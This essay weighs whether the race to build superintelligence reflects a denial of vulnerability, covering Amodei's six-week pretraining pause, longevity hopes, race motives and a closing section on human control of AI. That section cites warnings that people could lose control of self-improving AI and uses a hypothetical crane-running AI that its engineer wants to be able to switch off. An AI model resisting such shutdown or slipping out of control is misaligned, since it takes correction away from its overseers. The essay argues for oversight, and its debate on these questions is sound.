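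The American government has refused some limits on AI. In October 2026, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up his terms for the AI companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so it has accepted that something could go wrong.

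The fourth sign hardly fits. The industry doesn't punish people for saying that AI is dangerous, and it has made several of them rich. O'Sullivan recalls that OpenAI's board tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. This shows how hard it can be to restrain the head of a valuable company, but the board members didn't lose their seats for admitting a weakness.

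A government that expects a permanent lead in AI may still have a fantasy of invulnerability, but that depends partly on how quickly AI will improve itself. In November 2026, American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If AI soon begins to improve itself very quickly, even a lead of a few months might become permanent. If it doesn't, planning as though the lead would last would be a serious mistake. Even then, we would have to find out whether the government was disavowing its weakness or had just believed a bad forecast.

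### A six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, admits that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero and that Anthropic has made many mistakes. He writes that the industry needs to slow down, and that Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from an enormous amount of data.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the delay, from November to January, was meant mainly to improve the model's alignment (how far it does what people want) and to protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14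 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones.

A company that denied its limits would be unlikely to do this before an accident forced it to. But the delay may have slowed Anthropic only slightly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group expects the 14-day wait to matter more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Lifland (2026) reports these estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and argues for a pause followed by an agreement with China.

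Lifland mainly disagrees with Amodei's claim that "the right choices" can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, which the United States can't risk without an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the claim more than he argues for it.

If Amodei has an illusion, it is that enough care can make a very dangerous project safe. That is a fantasy of mastery, like that of the man who tracks his sleep and takes supplements, and Amodei could hold it while admitting a long list of dangers. But he may be wrong without deceiving himself, or he may be right. To call his belief disavowal, a critic would have to show that he half knows the risks are larger and won't accept it.

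Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely. David, the manager who kept cancelling his check-up, might similarly promise to see a cardiologist as soon as he felt ill. Such a promise is more reliable if someone else checks for problems first, and Anthropic has at least given outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. We will learn more about Amodei if they find something that would make the company lose its lead.

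### The defeat of ageing

Amodei began his career as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. He turned to AI because he thought it would speed up this work. In his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggested that AI might help double the human lifespan to about 150 years. The futurist Ray Kurzweil hopes to live much longer than that.

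A man who begins an essay with his own and his family's illnesses doesn't seem to be in denial. Kurzweil is a better candidate, but he has arranged for a company to freeze his body if he dies, in the hope that future doctors can revive him, which shows that he knows he may die. Nor does he behave as if he were safe. Unlike Carl, who left his seat belt off, Kurzweil takes every precaution he can find.

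Ending ageing would not make anyone invulnerable. If everyone's risk of death stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly that of an American in their early twenties, people would live for 1,000 years on average (1 ÷ 0.001) and then be killed by an accident, an infection or a murderer. They would still need food, friends and doctors. Someone who understood this could want to defeat ageing for the same reason others want to defeat cancer.

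In medicine, refusing to accept a limit is therefore weak evidence of disavowal. Smallpox killed people for centuries, and doctors were right to eradicate it rather than accept it as part of the human condition. It would be stronger evidence of disavowal if the head of a longevity company hid a failed trial from himself as well as from his investors.

The wish to defeat ageing can still lead people to expose others to danger. Suppose that rushing to build superintelligence would bring a cure for ageing in ten years instead of forty, but add a 5% chance that AI kills everyone. Oscar will almost certainly be dead in forty years, so he may think the risk is worth taking. His ten-year-old granddaughter, Pia, would be only fifty when the slower cure arrived, so rushing would endanger her for little benefit, except perhaps more time with her grandfather.

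Oscar wants to rush because he knows that he will die, not because he denies it. If he persuaded a government to take the risk, he would be using Pia's exposure to escape his own, which is what Gilson objects to. But he would be doing it as frankly as Ruth kept her pickers' passports.

Thelot's question about who would be saved raises a different problem. If only rich people could afford the cure, the result would be very unequal. That inequality wouldn't by itself make poor people easier to hurt, but it might over time. Death has ended the rule of many dictators, and one who never aged could rule for centuries.

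### Profit, compassion and fear

People may want superintelligence for reasons that have nothing to do with invulnerability. O'Sullivan attributes the pursuit to money, which easily explains Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Amodei attributes it partly to compassion, but he also openly admits to fear when he says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat fear as the main motive. They write that states compete "not from a desire for dominance" but because no higher authority will protect them. The Athenians at Melos said something similar before they killed the island's men. Even if a race begins in fear, the winner may dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe fully automated AI research as a "powerful lure" for states that want to overtake their rivals, which suggests that fear isn't the only motive.

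These motives lead to different choices. A developer who only feared China should slow down if China verifiably did the same. One who mainly wanted to cure diseases should be content with AI designed for medicine, if it worked as well as a general system and was easier to test. One who wanted money should change course when something else paid better. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't.

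Disavowal would better explain someone who had none of these reasons left and still could not bear to stop. Suppose China had agreed to inspections, medical AI was curing cancer, and shareholders preferred a slower pace, but a chief executive kept racing because he couldn't stand the thought of being second. Butler's account would fit him well. No developer has been in that position, so nobody knows which of them would stop.

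Each of these reasons can also serve as an excuse. A man who wants to be invulnerable can tell himself that he is racing for his country or for the sick, and he may be partly right.

### Is human control also a wish for mastery?

In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about how much authority people should give to machines, and whether humans should willingly step aside for a superintelligent AI (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang, one of MAIM's three proposers, warned against a handover of society or a loss of control. Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote that society should never sacrifice self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security".

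The dispute was about who should make decisions. A critic could go further and say that people who insist on controlling AI completely are the ones with a fantasy of mastery, because they want to build something far more capable than themselves and be sure it will never surprise them. Hendrycks and colleagues even quote the mathematician John von Neumann's prediction, "All unstable processes we shall control."

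But they quote it in a passage about how limited that control is. They say today's safeguards are not very reliable, and that people would probably lose control of AI if they let it improve itself at full speed. They want constant monitoring and correction because no one can design a single solution in advance for every way that AI might fail.

Laura, the engineer at the port, wants to be able to switch off Quay, the AI that runs the cranes, because she may have given it the wrong goal or missed a fault. Her reason is close to what Gilson calls epistemic vulnerability, an openness to being wrong. She would lack that openness if she refused to let Quay do anything she had not predicted, even when it had found a safer way to unload a ship.

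Laura can make mistakes with the switch too. She might turn Quay off because its advice embarrassed her, or to strand a rival's cargo, so somebody needs to be able to overrule her. If Quay could suffer, her power over it might be a form of domination. She would then have to admit that she could be wrong about what Quay feels as well as what it might do.
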